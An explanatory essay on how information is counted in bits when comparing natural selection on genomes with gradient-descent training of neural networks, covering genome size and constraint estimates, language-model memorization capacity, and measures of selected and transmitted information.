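# Stored, selected and transmitted information in evolution and neural network training

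## What a bit counts in a genome and in a trained network

Natural selection and gradient descent both adjust a long string of stored values, a little at a time, until whatever the string builds or runs performs better. In evolution the string is a genome, the DNA sequence that an organism inherits, and in machine learning it is the weights of a neural network, the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. Biologists have used information theory to describe selection since the early 1960s, and writers on artificial intelligence now use it to ask how closely training resembles evolution. Both groups measure information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

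Comparisons in bits have put training both ahead of evolution and behind it, depending on the kind of training. According to *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, natural selection among hominids could pick up only "a handful of information-theoretic bits per generation". Gradient descent computes a correction for every one of a network's billions or trillions of weights each time it processes a batch of text, and the supplement concludes that a thousand batches can teach a network much more than a thousand generations write into a genome. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calculates that a language model receives at most one bit per attempt when it practises long tasks and learns only whether it passed or failed. That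 is less than the supplement's figure for a generation of hominids, even though an attempt can run to the length of several novels. The exact ratio means little, because a generation covers the births and deaths of a whole population, while an attempt is one run of one model.

Even with better-matched steps, the comparison would be ambiguous, because "bits" can refer to three different quantities, and the same object can have a lot of one and none of another. Bits can measure how much information a genome or a network holds, how improbable it is that chance would produce something as good, or how much of the final configuration came from the environment or the training data.

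### What changes in a gene pool and what changes in a network

A genome is a DNA sequence made of four kinds of nucleotide, A, C, G and T, and each position in the sequence is a site. Members of a species differ at many sites. An individual's genome barely changes during its life, so it is the gene pool that evolves, which is all the gene variants in a population and their frequencies.

Mutation alters single genomes, usually by miscopying a site, so each new variant enters the population as one copy. A mutation is no more likely to happen because it would help its bearer. Recombination mixes the DNA of two parents. It puts existing variants into new combinations without creating new ones at a site, so a useful variant can be separated from harmful ones. David MacKay showed that selection can gather information faster with recombination than in a population that reproduces asexually. *On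 Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* places this result in a line of work going back to the geneticist Motoo Kimura. Selection makes variants more common if they raise fitness, the expected number of offspring. Chance also changes how common variants are, most of all in small populations, and biologists call this drift.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, simulated one of the simplest cases, a population of 40 with two variants at a single site. One variant starts as a single copy and gives its bearers a 5% fitness advantage. This variant tends to spread, but across many repeat runs its success never becomes certain, because mutation keeps reintroducing the other variant, which drift sometimes carries to high frequency.

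A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, and the weights are the constants in that arithmetic. Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the output is bad. For each weight one can compute how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The list of all these slopes is the gradient, ∇L, and gradient descent moves every weight a small distance against its slope:

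w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights and η for the step size. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent, computes each step's gradient from a random sample of the training data.

None of this requires a population or any deaths, but *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) still classes it as cumulative selection acting on the weights. Although the changes are not random, because the gradient points them towards lower loss, the paper argues that such cases meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for selection (variation, inheritance and differences in success), even if the name "natural selection" does not fit them. The label hardly matters for counting bits, because every count below is based on where a process starts and where it ends. It matters more that mutations can change how an organism develops, whereas gradient descent adjusts numbers inside an architecture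 that engineers have fixed, as *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* concedes in a footnote. The two processes therefore search different sets of possible configurations, and how improbable a result is depends on the set being searched.

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, used a list of about 100,000. In pretraining, a model goes through a huge body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is low if the model gave the actual next token a high probability, so every token in the text supplies a correction. Outcome-based reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model writes out an attempt at a task, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of software, and a checker gives the whole attempt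 a single grade based on the end result. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that a token from a list of that size can carry about 16 bits, and about 3 once the model has learned to anticipate most of the text. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most 1 bit, for an attempt that may take 10,000 tokens or a million. Yet reinforcement learning works, and sometimes shows strong gains within ten steps. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) suggests, in an argument that its author labels speculative, that this is because the grade concerns only success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting tokens has little to do with any particular task. The essay accepts that a model could never learn language from scratch one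 bit at a time, which is why reinforcement learning of this sort needs a strong pretrained model to start from. If the argument is right, the number of incoming bits is not enough to predict how much a model will improve. One also needs a count that refers to the score, meaning the quantity used to rank configurations, such as fitness, loss or reward.

### Surprisal, entropy and their relatives

Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948. Its simplest quantity attaches to a single event. If x has probability p(x), its surprisal is

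s(x) = log₂(1/p(x)) = −log₂ p(x)

An event with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Surprisal is defined with a logarithm so that the surprisals of independent events add up. The pretraining loss on a token is that token's surprisal under the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens.

Entropy is the average surprisal of a variable X over everything it might turn out to be:

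H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

A site where all four nucleotides are equally likely has an entropy of 2 bits. A pass-or-fail grade has an entropy of 1 bit if the model passes half the time, but only about 0.08 bits if it passes one time in a hundred, because the grade is then almost always a fail. A pass-or-fail grade therefore provides at most one bit per attempt, and can provide much less.

High entropy is no sign of knowledge. A stretch of DNA that mutation has thoroughly scrambled has as much entropy as DNA can have, and nobody could learn anything about the world from it. *Evolutionary rates of information gain and decay in fluctuating environments* (2021) separates the two matters: how much a part of the genome varies, and whether its variation is "about" anything in the organism's surroundings. For aboutness one needs mutual information:

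I(E;X) = Σ p(e,x) log₂[p(e,x) / (p(e)p(x))] = H(X) − H(X|E)

E is the environment and X is the organism or network that results. The term p(e,x) is the probability of finding the two together, and H(X|E) is the average entropy left in X once E is known. Mutual information is zero if E and X are independent. It is also symmetric, so knowing E reduces uncertainty about X by as much as knowing X reduces uncertainty about E. *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) begins with the example of cacti and dry places, each of which suggests the other.

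The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions, ψ and φ, over the same possibilities:

D(ψ‖φ) = Σ ψ(x) log₂[ψ(x)/φ(x)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(ψ‖φ) is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as ψ puts more of its weight where φ puts little. Swapping ψ and φ generally changes its value. Hledík and colleagues take ψ to be the distribution of genotypes that evolution produces with selection, and φ the distribution it would produce without selection. Here φ is a baseline, the probability distribution over configurations that would hold without selection or training. For a network, the natural baseline is the distribution from which the starting weights are randomly drawn.

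Suppose selection fixes the nucleotide at each of n sites and leaves the other sites random. The divergence from a uniform baseline is then 2n bits. Selection on most sites is weaker. If selection gives one nucleotide a probability of 70% and each of the others 10%, the site adds about 0.64 bits.

Peck and Waxman dispute that such a divergence measures information. They argue that if only two genotypes are possible, learning which one an organism has answers a single yes-or-no question, so the genotype can hold at most one bit about the environment. Kimura's 1961 measure exceeds this limit. It assigns log₂(1/p) bits to a variant that starts at frequency p and takes over the population, which comes to 10 bits if the variant started in one individual in 1,024. A divergence from a baseline in which one genotype is rare can exceed the limit in the same way. Peck and Waxman regard these figures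 as nonsensical.

Kimura's critics are right about mutual information, but his 10 bits can validly be read as a surprisal. Under drift alone, a variant at frequency p has probability p of eventually taking over, so log₂(1/p) measures how surprising the takeover would be without selection. Kimura and his critics were counting different things, so neither figure is a correction of the other.

Description length connects probability with storage. A code gives each possible object its own string of binary digits, and it saves space by giving shorter strings to more common objects. Theorists usually consider codes in which no string is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each one ends. The average length of the best such code is at least the entropy and exceeds it by less than one digit. For a single object without a probability distribution, one can use its Kolmogorov complexity,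 which is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. No general method can compute this length, and it depends somewhat on the programming language. In practice, people compress the object and treat the size of the result as an upper bound.

### Three counts

Stored information is the number of bits that a genome or a set of weights holds. The term always needs a qualifier because those bits can be counted in several ways. File size counts everything as written, at two bits per nucleotide or however many bits the computer uses for each weight. Compressed size is what remains after repetition is removed. Capacity is the most that the genome or network can hold, whatever it holds now. The part that affects function excludes everything that could be scrambled without consequence. These measures can differ widely. The human genome takes about 700 megabytes as a file, and Peck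 and Waxman put the share that selection demonstrably protects from change at 7% or more.

Even the functional part of a genome is little evidence of how its contents got there. Peck and Waxman show this with a standard model of evolution in which the effect of every site depends on all the others, an extreme form of epistasis. A population starts with one random genome of 5 million sites and improves through single mutations until no more would help, which takes only about 17 mutations. Any change at any site then lowers fitness, so counting functional sites at two bits each gives 10 million bits, even though nearly the whole sequence is unchanged from the random starting genome.

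Selected information is the surprisal of doing at least as well by chance. With P₀ for the baseline,

selected information of x = −log₂ P₀(a draw scores at least as well as x)

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this as a general measure for optimizers in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). If the baseline weights all Ω possible configurations equally, and Q of them are at least as good as x (including x itself), the formula reduces to log₂(Ω/Q). In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), the second best of eight outcomes has log₂(8/2) = 2 bits.

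Peck and Waxman arrive at almost the same number from description length. They label every possible type of organism with a binary code word and compare two ways of assigning the words. One is arbitrary, and the other gives the shortest words to the fittest types, which makes sense for someone who expects natural selection to produce fit organisms. The expected saving in word length for an organism of type x is always within 4 bits of log₂(Ω/Q), a negligible difference for a genome with thousands of selected bits.

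The count depends heavily on the baseline, and people disagree about whether any baseline is the right one. In the discussion beneath *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader pointed out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and argued that working out such default probabilities is the entire problem. The formula doesn't solve that problem, but anyone who uses it has to state a baseline, so two people who report different numbers for the same genome can at least check whether they started from the same P₀.

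Transmitted information is the mutual information I(E;X) between the final configuration X and the environment or data E that shaped it. For a network, E is the training data and X is the finished weights. Biologists have long agreed that information flows from the environment into the genome, but Frank (2009), in *Natural Selection Maximizes Fisher Information*, thought it unclear which measure describes the flow. He proposed Fisher information, which reflects how sharply a probability distribution changes with a parameter. Fisher information does not come in bits, although he relates it to Shannon's measures.

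Calculating mutual information requires a probability for each environment that might have occurred, but any actual lineage has had only one history. Sampling organisms from many places does not help much. Peck and Waxman show that the estimate for any one pairing of organism and environment cannot exceed log₂ of the number of individuals, which is under 300 bits even with one individual for every atom in the visible universe. A genome of ordinary size might carry thousands or millions of bits. It is also often unclear which variables should represent the environment. Coevolution removes this second difficulty in special cases. When a virus and an immune response adapt to each other, as in work that *Evolutionary rates of information gain and decay in fluctuating environments* cites, the sequences on one side can serve as the environment of the other.

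### Twelve bits, counted three ways

A toy case distinguishes the three counts. Take a string of 12 binary digits. Its score is the number of its first four digits that match a four-digit target, and the other eight don't affect it. Four fair coin tosses set the target separately in each world. In the baseline, 12 coin tosses determine the string. Some process then produces a string whose first four digits all match its world's target and whose other eight are random.

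The string's file size and capacity are both 12 bits, since it can take any of 4,096 forms. Only 4 of those bits affect function. The selected information is 4 bits because 256 of the 4,096 forms match the target perfectly, and log₂(4,096/256) = 4. The transmitted information is also 4 bits, because the string has 12 bits of entropy to someone who knows nothing about the world and 8 bits, all random filler, to someone who knows the target, and 12 − 8 = 4. The table gives this case and four variations on it.

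| Case | Stored (file size) | Selected | Transmitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect match, target differs between worlds | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Perfect match, same target in every world | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Perfect match, plus a copy of eight unscored digits | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Three matches suffice | 12 | 1.68 | 1.68 to 4 |
| All four scored digits wrong | 12 | 0 | 4 |

Suppose every world has the same target, say 1011. A random string still has a one in sixteen chance of matching it, so selected information stays at 4 bits. Transmitted information falls to zero, because the environment no longer varies and there is nothing to learn about it from the string. This holds even if the process found the target by producing random strings and discarding the failures. Widening the range of worlds to include some with different targets can bring the 4 bits back. Transmitted information thus depends on the range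 of worlds, much as selected information depends on the baseline. For features that all habitats share, such as gravity, it is not obvious which range to use.

Suppose the targets vary again, and each world also contains eight random digits that don't affect the score. The process copies these digits into the last eight places of the string, replacing the filler. The world now determines the whole string, so transmitted information rises to 12 bits. The chance of scoring as well at random hasn't changed, so selected information is still 4 bits. Pretraining plausibly does a lot of this kind of copying. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the exact wording of a hasty discussion board comment as an example of low-value text. A model that memorizes such a comment has drawn bits from its data that won't help it write software.

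A looser score passes any string in which at least three of the four digits match, and counts all passing strings as equally good. Five of the sixteen possible patterns then pass, one that matches everywhere and four that miss in exactly one place. Selected information is log₂(16/5), or about 1.68 bits, for a perfect match as well as a near miss, because both now score the same. Transmitted information depends on how often the process produces each pattern. It is also about 1.68 bits if the process produces the five passing patterns equally often, but 4 bits if it always produces the perfect match.

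The last row of the table comes from an objection that Peck and Waxman raise against Shannon's measure. A perverse process gets all four scored digits wrong in every world. Flipping each of those digits recovers the target without error, so transmitted information is 4 bits, the same as for the perfect match. Selected information is zero, because every possible string scores at least as well. Divergence from baseline, taken within a single world, also fails to distinguish good results from bad ones. The process concentrates its results on 256 of the 4,096 strings, which gives 4 bits whether those strings are the best or the worst. Mutual information measures how closely organisms correspond to their environments, so it would be just as high if cacti grew in swamps and water lilies in deserts.

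None of the figures in the table depends on how much effort the process took, whether measured in deaths, generations or computation. Producing random strings until one matches the target perfectly takes 16 strings on average, while a process with direct access to the target needs one, but both end up with the same three counts. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky treated effort as a separate question, since a problem that is hard for one search method may be trivial for another.

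One finished string can have more stored and transmitted information than another but less selected information. The copier from the third row of the table has 12 bits stored in file size, 4 selected and 12 transmitted. A second string has only six digits, all of which count towards its score and match its target. It stores 6 bits in file size, and it has 6 bits of selected information because only one of the 64 possible strings scores as well. It has no transmitted information because its target is the same in every world.

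## Stored information: how much genomes and weights hold

A string of 12 binary digits, only four of which affect function, stores 12 bits by file size and 4 bits by the part that affects function. Genomes and neural networks have the same kind of gap on a far larger scale, and their stored information can also be measured by compressed size or capacity. Depending on the measure, one human genome can hold 4 megabytes (MB) or nearly 800 MB.

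### The human genome as a file

*The complete sequence of a human genome* (Nurk et al., 2022) reports a gapless sequence of every human chromosome except Y, totaling 3.055 billion base pairs. A base pair is a nucleotide and its partner on the opposite DNA strand. The partner adds no information, because A always pairs with T and C with G. The Y chromosome brings the total to about 3.12 billion base pairs, or about 780 MB at 2 bits each. Counts based on older sequences, which had gaps, are closer to the 700 MB that Peck and Waxman use. These figures cover one copy of the genome. Every person has two, one from each parent, but they are so alike that the second adds little information.

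Genome size is a poor guide to how much genetic information an organism needs. The lungfish genome is 60 times as large as the human one, according to *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, and the largest flowering plant genomes are about a thousand times the size of the smallest.

A DNA compressor goes through the sequence in order and, before each nucleotide, assigns probabilities to A, C, G and T. It then encodes the actual nucleotide in about as many bits as its surprisal, so better predictions make a smaller file. JARVIS3 (Sousa, Pinho and Pratas, 2024) combines two kinds of prediction. Some of its models base their predictions on which nucleotide has usually followed the last few. Others look for an earlier place where the last dozen or so nucleotides also occurred, and predict that the sequence will continue as it did there. JARVIS3 reduces a complete human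 genome to about 539 MB, or 1.4 bits per nucleotide.

What DNA does has no effect on how well it compresses. Sequences that have copied themselves throughout the genome compress well even if they are useless, while scrambled DNA hardly compresses at all. The compressed size also depends on what data the recipient already has. Silva, Pratas and Pinho (2020), in *Efficient DNA sequence compression with neural networks*, put a human genome at about 580 MB on its own and at 4 MB when the recipient has a reference genome to copy from. With a gorilla genome as the reference, their program needs only about 0.4 bits per human nucleotide.

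### The part under purifying selection

To find the part of a genome that affects function, biologists look for purifying selection, the removal of harmful mutations. Harmful mutations leave their carriers with fewer descendants, so the sequences of two species diverge more slowly where mutations do harm than where they do none and the rate depends only on mutation. To detect this slowdown, biologists compare the sequences with DNA that is not under selection. They mostly use ancestral repeats, the remains of self-copying DNA that inserted itself into the genome before the species separated. These repeats almost always evolve as if they had no function.

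In *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (2014), Rands, Meader and colleagues studied insertions and deletions, which are mutations that add or remove nucleotides. A simple model predicts the distances between these mutations in neutral DNA. The team aligned the genomes of two mammals and found far more long stretches without insertions or deletions than the model predicts. They used the excess to estimate the amount of DNA from which selection had removed such mutations.

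Distant relatives share less of this DNA than close ones. The method finds about 111 million constrained base pairs between humans and horses, but only 69 million between humans and mice, whose sequences have diverged further. Rands and colleagues explain the decline by turnover, in which some DNA loses its function while other DNA gains one. In their model, the amount that two species still share is

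a·e^(−bd)

where a is the amount of functional DNA in either species, d is the divergence between them and b is the rate of turnover. Half of the functional DNA outside the protein-coding sequences turns over in about 127 million years, whereas coding sequences take over a billion. Extending the curve back to zero divergence gives the amount at work in humans today, 220 to 286 million base pairs, or 7.1 to 9.2% of the genome. At 2 bits each that is 55 to 72 MB. The extrapolation assumes that the total has stayed constant, which Rands and colleagues call a parsimonious assumption without a formal justification. Peck and Waxman's 49 MB comes from taking 7% of their smaller file.

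Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023) reached a higher estimate from a larger comparison. In *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, they aligned the genomes of 240 species, scored each position by how much less often it had changed than drift would predict, and compared the scores with those of ancestral repeats. At least 332 million base pairs of the human genome (10.7%, or 83 MB) appear to be under constraint, but the team could identify only 101 million of these individually with reasonable confidence. Chris Ponting, who had worked on the lower estimate, notes in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (2023) that the new method did not account for known differences in mutation rate between regions of the genome.

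Comparisons between species can miss DNA that became functional recently. Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, avoided this problem by using variation among living people, where harmful variants tend to stay rare. They infer that about 7 to 9% of new mutations outside coding sequences are harmful, most of them only weakly. Less than a fifth of these harmful mutations fall in the 5% of noncoding sites that have changed least across mammals or primates. This method makes different assumptions but gives a similar percentage, which is some reassurance about the total, although a percentage of mutations is not quite the same as a percentage of sites.

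Much higher figures rest on a different definition of function. The claim that about 80% of the genome is functional, which would be more than 600 MB, comes from the ENCODE project, which mapped biochemical activity across the genome. Rands and colleagues object that this share depends on which experiments a laboratory runs and where it sets its statistical cutoffs. A cell can also copy or bind a piece of DNA without affecting the organism.

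Even for constrained DNA, 2 bits per site is a maximum, because many sites tolerate more than one nucleotide. If two of the four nucleotides work equally well, the site specifies only 1 bit. Cells read coding DNA in groups of three, and at some positions any nucleotide gives the same protein. Christmas and colleagues found constraint at 18.5% of those positions, compared with 74% of the positions where every change alters the protein. The 50 to 80 MB figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on functional information than to a measurement of it. It is an even rougher guide to how much information selection added, since selection can preserve a sequence that arose by chance.

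### How much a network can memorize

Engineers usually measure a network's size by its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Nearly all of them are weights. A language model with 8 billion parameters takes up 32 gigabytes (GB) if each parameter is stored in 32 bits, or 16 GB at 16 bits, which is now common.

Most of those digits matter little. Engineers can round a language model's weights to fewer than 2 bits each and keep much of its usefulness, as Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?*. Rounding is more like a rough test of which part of the file affects function than like compressing a genome, because it permanently loses the original weights and usually makes the model somewhat worse.

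To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues used the fact that a model assigns a higher probability to a sequence when it has stored something about it. The higher probability lowers the sequence's surprisal under the model, and so reduces the number of bits needed to encode it with the model's help. The number of bits saved is the amount stored. With ordinary text, a model can predict a sentence either because it has stored that sentence or because it has learned English, and the measure would combine the two. The team therefore trained models on random tokens, in which there is nothing to learn except the sequences themselves.

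Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries log₂(2,048) = 11 bits, and each sequence carries 704 bits. The models used the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with one to eight layers and between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Each trained for a million steps on datasets of many different sizes. The models stored small datasets in full. As the datasets grew, the number of stored bits rose and then levelled off at a value that depended on model size. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, this value was about 25 million bits, the content of about 36,000 sequences.

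Across models with 16-bit weights, the plateau averaged 3.51 bits per parameter, and individual models ranged from about 2.9 to 3.9. The often quoted 3.6 is the rounded slope of a line fitted to such results. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83, so nearly all of the extra bits went unused. These numbers are lower bounds on capacity, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most.

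For real text, Morris and colleagues separate what they call unintended memorization from generalization. Their example is a model that correctly gives the 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰, which it may have stored or may have calculated. To tell the two apart, they bring in a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language, usually a larger one trained on much more text. With x for the text, θ for the reference model and θ̂ for the model under study,

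unintended memorization = H(x|θ) − H(x|θ, θ̂)

H is the length of the shortest encoding of x, given the models after the bar. The formula measures the bits that the studied model saves beyond those the reference model already saves. Any other bits it saves count as generalization.

Models trained on small collections of text mostly memorized them. Predictions for unseen text got worse as the collection approached the model's capacity, then improved quickly once the collection exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room for each passage has to store what the passages share. Given the first half of a passage, models trained on the largest collections were no more likely to reproduce the rest exactly if the passage was in their training data. Their successes therefore came from generalization, and a model can evidently be full without holding many copies of its training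 data.

### Why the bits per parameter differ

Other experiments have produced different constants. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on invented biographies and found that they stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the random-token measurement on adapters, which are small sets of new weights trained on top of a frozen network. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, to learn one random label for each four-token input.

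| Measurement | Data | Bits per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit weights | Random tokens | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit weights | Random tokens | 3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues, whole network | Random tokens | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters on a small model | Random tokens | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures to each fact | Invented biographies | 2 |
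| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures to each fact | Invented biographies | 1 |
| Song and Ye | One random label per input | 0.785 |

Part of the spread comes from the length of training. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure doubled when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training instead of 100. When Tan and colleagues trained a whole network, they measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000, and the number was still rising slowly. The experiments also count different things. A random-token test counts every reduction in surprisal at all 64 positions, while Song and Ye count only the label at the end of each input. A model trained on biographies must use some of its weights for the sentences that carry the facts. Nobody has worked out how much of the gap each difference explains.

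The number of bits stored per parameter also depends on where the trained weights are in the network. Transformers alternate between attention layers, which carry information between places in the text, and MLP layers, which process each place separately. Tan and colleagues compared adapters of about 37,000 parameters and measured 3.06 bits per parameter in the MLP layers but 2.03 in the attention layers. Another of their adapters, on a network whose frozen weights were random, stored only 0.71. That network's outputs were too small to give any token a probability above about 2%, so even perfect storage could have saved only half of the 11 bits per token. After the team added one trainable number that multiplied the outputs, the same adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, more than on a pretrained network with the same addition.

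Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, question whether the number of bits stored per parameter is constant. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France", showing each fact up to 40,000 times, until the models recalled every one. The number of facts that a model could learn grew exponentially with its width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. This does not by itself show that the models store more than 3.6 bits per parameter, because the exponential law leaves out the embedding table, which holds the weights that represent each person, place or relation and grows with the number of items. Basareh and colleagues also count recalled facts without converting them into bits.

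Kajitsuka and Sato proved that about √N parameters are enough to memorize N facts, but file size still limits how much a network can store. If each fact is an independent yes or no, N facts take N bits to store, so √N parameters suffice only if each has about √N bits of precision. Bits per parameter therefore depends on the network and its training, and a measured value is useful for models that resemble the ones in the experiment. At 3.5 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters would have a capacity of about 3.5 GB, but that extrapolates to a model 400 times as large as any in the measurement.

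Indirect evidence suggests that capacity still matters at that size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked obscure factual questions of 93 models with publicly known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. Newer models were no better than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved quickly at reasoning. Li argues that this is because a model can't work out an arbitrary fact from other knowledge. If an institution was founded at some time between 1500 and 2025, storing its founding year takes about 9 bits, and better training methods cannot reduce that.

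A model with room to memorize its training set can still learn the general rule instead. Song and Ye's main experiment used division in arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number, as a clock wraps around at 12. With the prime 113, a training set of half the possible equations has 6,328 answers, which take about 43,000 bits to memorize. By their constant for bits per parameter, this would fill a model of about 55,000 parameters. Yet slightly smaller models answered nearly all the equations correctly, including those absent from training, so they must have found something more compact than a list of answers. Somewhat larger models had room for the list but still learned the general rule without memorizing first. Whether a model memorized or generalized depended largely on which solution training reached sooner.

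### A full file with nothing learned

An untrained network has the same file size as a trained one. Suppose its 8 billion weights are independent random draws from a bell curve, stored in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. Each weight then has about 10.5 bits of entropy rather than 16, because the format uses 8 bits for a number's order of magnitude, and draws from a single bell curve use only a few of the available magnitudes. A compressor could shrink the 16 GB file by about a third, to about 10.5 GB, but no compressor can be expected to shrink it further. None of those bits came from text, so the network can't predict words. By Morris and colleagues' measure, it has memorized nothing and its entire capacity is still available.

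In practice, software makes the draws with a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short number, the seed, into a long stream of digits that looks random. Anyone with the program and the seed can recreate all 16 GB exactly, so the file's Kolmogorov complexity is at most a few kilobytes. Someone without the seed has no practical way to compress the file below about 10.5 GB. Yet if the generator is known and the seed has 64 bits, there are only 2⁶⁴ possible files, so their entropy is at most 64 bits. *The complexity landscape of viral genomes* explains that Shannon's entropy treats a sequence as the output of a random source, while Kolmogorov complexity also takes account of any procedure that could have produced it.

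Neutral DNA is the evolutionary counterpart of random initial weights. It makes up most of the human genome, takes 2 bits per site in the file like any other DNA, and often resists compression. Its sequence is largely a record of copying errors that selection neither favoured nor removed. That record can show who is related to whom, but it contains almost no information about how to survive in a given environment. Unlike the initial weights, neutral DNA can't be regenerated from a seed, because the errors were separate physical accidents. The closest thing to a short description is the genome of a relative with much of the same history. For example, a human genome can be compressed to 0.4 bits per nucleotide using a gorilla's genome as a reference.

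### Describing a network by its recipe

The seed also helps to describe a network after training. Gradient descent is a fixed procedure, and the seed determines its random choices, such as the order of the training data. If the hardware does its arithmetic in the same order each time, the code, data and seed together reproduce the trained weights exactly. The Kolmogorov complexity of a trained network is therefore no greater than the combined length of its code, data and seed.

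In the memorization experiments, the model that stored 25 million bits learned them from random tokens. If a pseudorandom generator supplied those tokens, a short program and its seeds can reproduce both the dataset and the trained weights. The model's complexity is then a few kilobytes, although it has memorized about 3 MB. Both figures are correct, because the larger one measures how much data the weights save someone who lacks the seeds and would otherwise have to write out the sequences in full.

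The recipe for a large language model includes its training text, so it is usually no shorter than the resulting weights. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters whose training text takes up about 7,000 GB, roughly 200 times the size of its weights, so passing on the model by copying the weights requires far less data. The recipe is short only for someone who already has the text, just as a human genome can be compressed to 4 MB for someone who has a reference genome. A network that learns a board game purely by playing against itself also has a short recipe, since it needs only the rules, the code and the seed.

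Claims about the complexity of a network therefore need to state what the reader is assumed to have. A few thousand lines of training code are a short description of the model only if the reader already has the training data. Having billions of parameters doesn't show that a model is complex, because the parameter count determines the file size, which is the same before training. Even with a short description, the model can take a long time to obtain, because decoding it means running the whole of training again, and Kolmogorov complexity places no limit on computation.

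## Selected information: how improbable the result is

Training doesn't change the size of a network's file, but it moves the weights to settings that random initialization would almost never produce. Selected information measures how rare those settings are. One-in-a-million settings have about 20 bits, and one-in-a-trillion settings have about 40.

### One formula under three names

Molecular biologist Jack Szostak introduced the formula in 2003 as "functional information", a way to compare molecules such as RNAs and proteins. To calculate it, one chooses a function, such as binding a particular target, and finds the fraction of all possible sequences that perform it at least as well as a given molecule. The molecule's functional information is minus log₂ of that fraction.

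In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky applies the same idea to any process that seems to pursue a goal. If one of a switch's two settings saves the world and the other destroys it, forcing the switch to the good setting takes 1 bit, because half of the settings are that good. Yudkowsky interprets the bits as a measure of how much the outcome would surprise someone who believed that nothing was steering towards it. The outcomes he ranks can be states of the whole world, whereas selected information ranks genomes or weights, and the two measures can give very different numbers.

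Peck and Waxman describe their measure, log₂(Ω/Q), as a special case of functional information. Ω is the number of possible types of organism, and Q is the number of those types that are at least as fit as the one observed. Peck and Waxman also found a similar quantity in the appendix of a 2000 paper by Christoph Adami and colleagues. In the main text, Adami and colleagues recommended counting sites under selection instead.

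Peck and Waxman give the name reproductive information to the saving in word length that stays within 4 bits of this formula. The words run from shortest to longest: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. The word in place b has log₂(b+1) digits, rounded down. Let L_u be the average length of the observed type's word over all possible ways of assigning the first Ω words, and L_s the average over only those ways that give earlier words to fitter types. In these terms, the theorem is

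|(L_u − L_s) − log₂(Ω/Q)| < 4

With 14 types of unequal fitness, the 14 words have 34 digits in total, so the average length L_u is 34/14, or 2.43. The fittest type gets a one-digit word, which saves 1.43 bits, while log₂(14/1) is 3.81. The least fit type gets a three-digit word, which is 0.57 bits longer than L_u, while log₂(14/14) is zero. The difference between the bits saved and the logarithm stays this small however many types there are, because the length of a word grows with the logarithm of its place in the list, which keeps L_u close to log₂ Ω and L_s close to log₂ Q.

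The theorem also works in reverse. The Ω types can be ranked by fitness in Ω! different orders, and finding a particular type living in an environment shortens the description of that environment's order by log₂(Ω/Q) bits, again to within 4 bits. Peck and Waxman regard this symmetry, which mutual information also has, as a reason to call their quantity information. Unlike mutual information, their quantity applies to one organism in one environment, but calculating it requires knowing how many of the possible types are at least as fit.

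### A local peak among 5 million sites

Counting functional sites gave 10 million bits for a genome that had changed by only about 17 mutations. The selected information for the same genome is far smaller. The example is the most extreme form of the NK model, which Stuart Kauffman and colleagues developed in the late 1980s. Each possible genome has a fitness drawn independently at random, so knowing one genome's fitness doesn't help predict the fitness of genomes that differ from it by one nucleotide.

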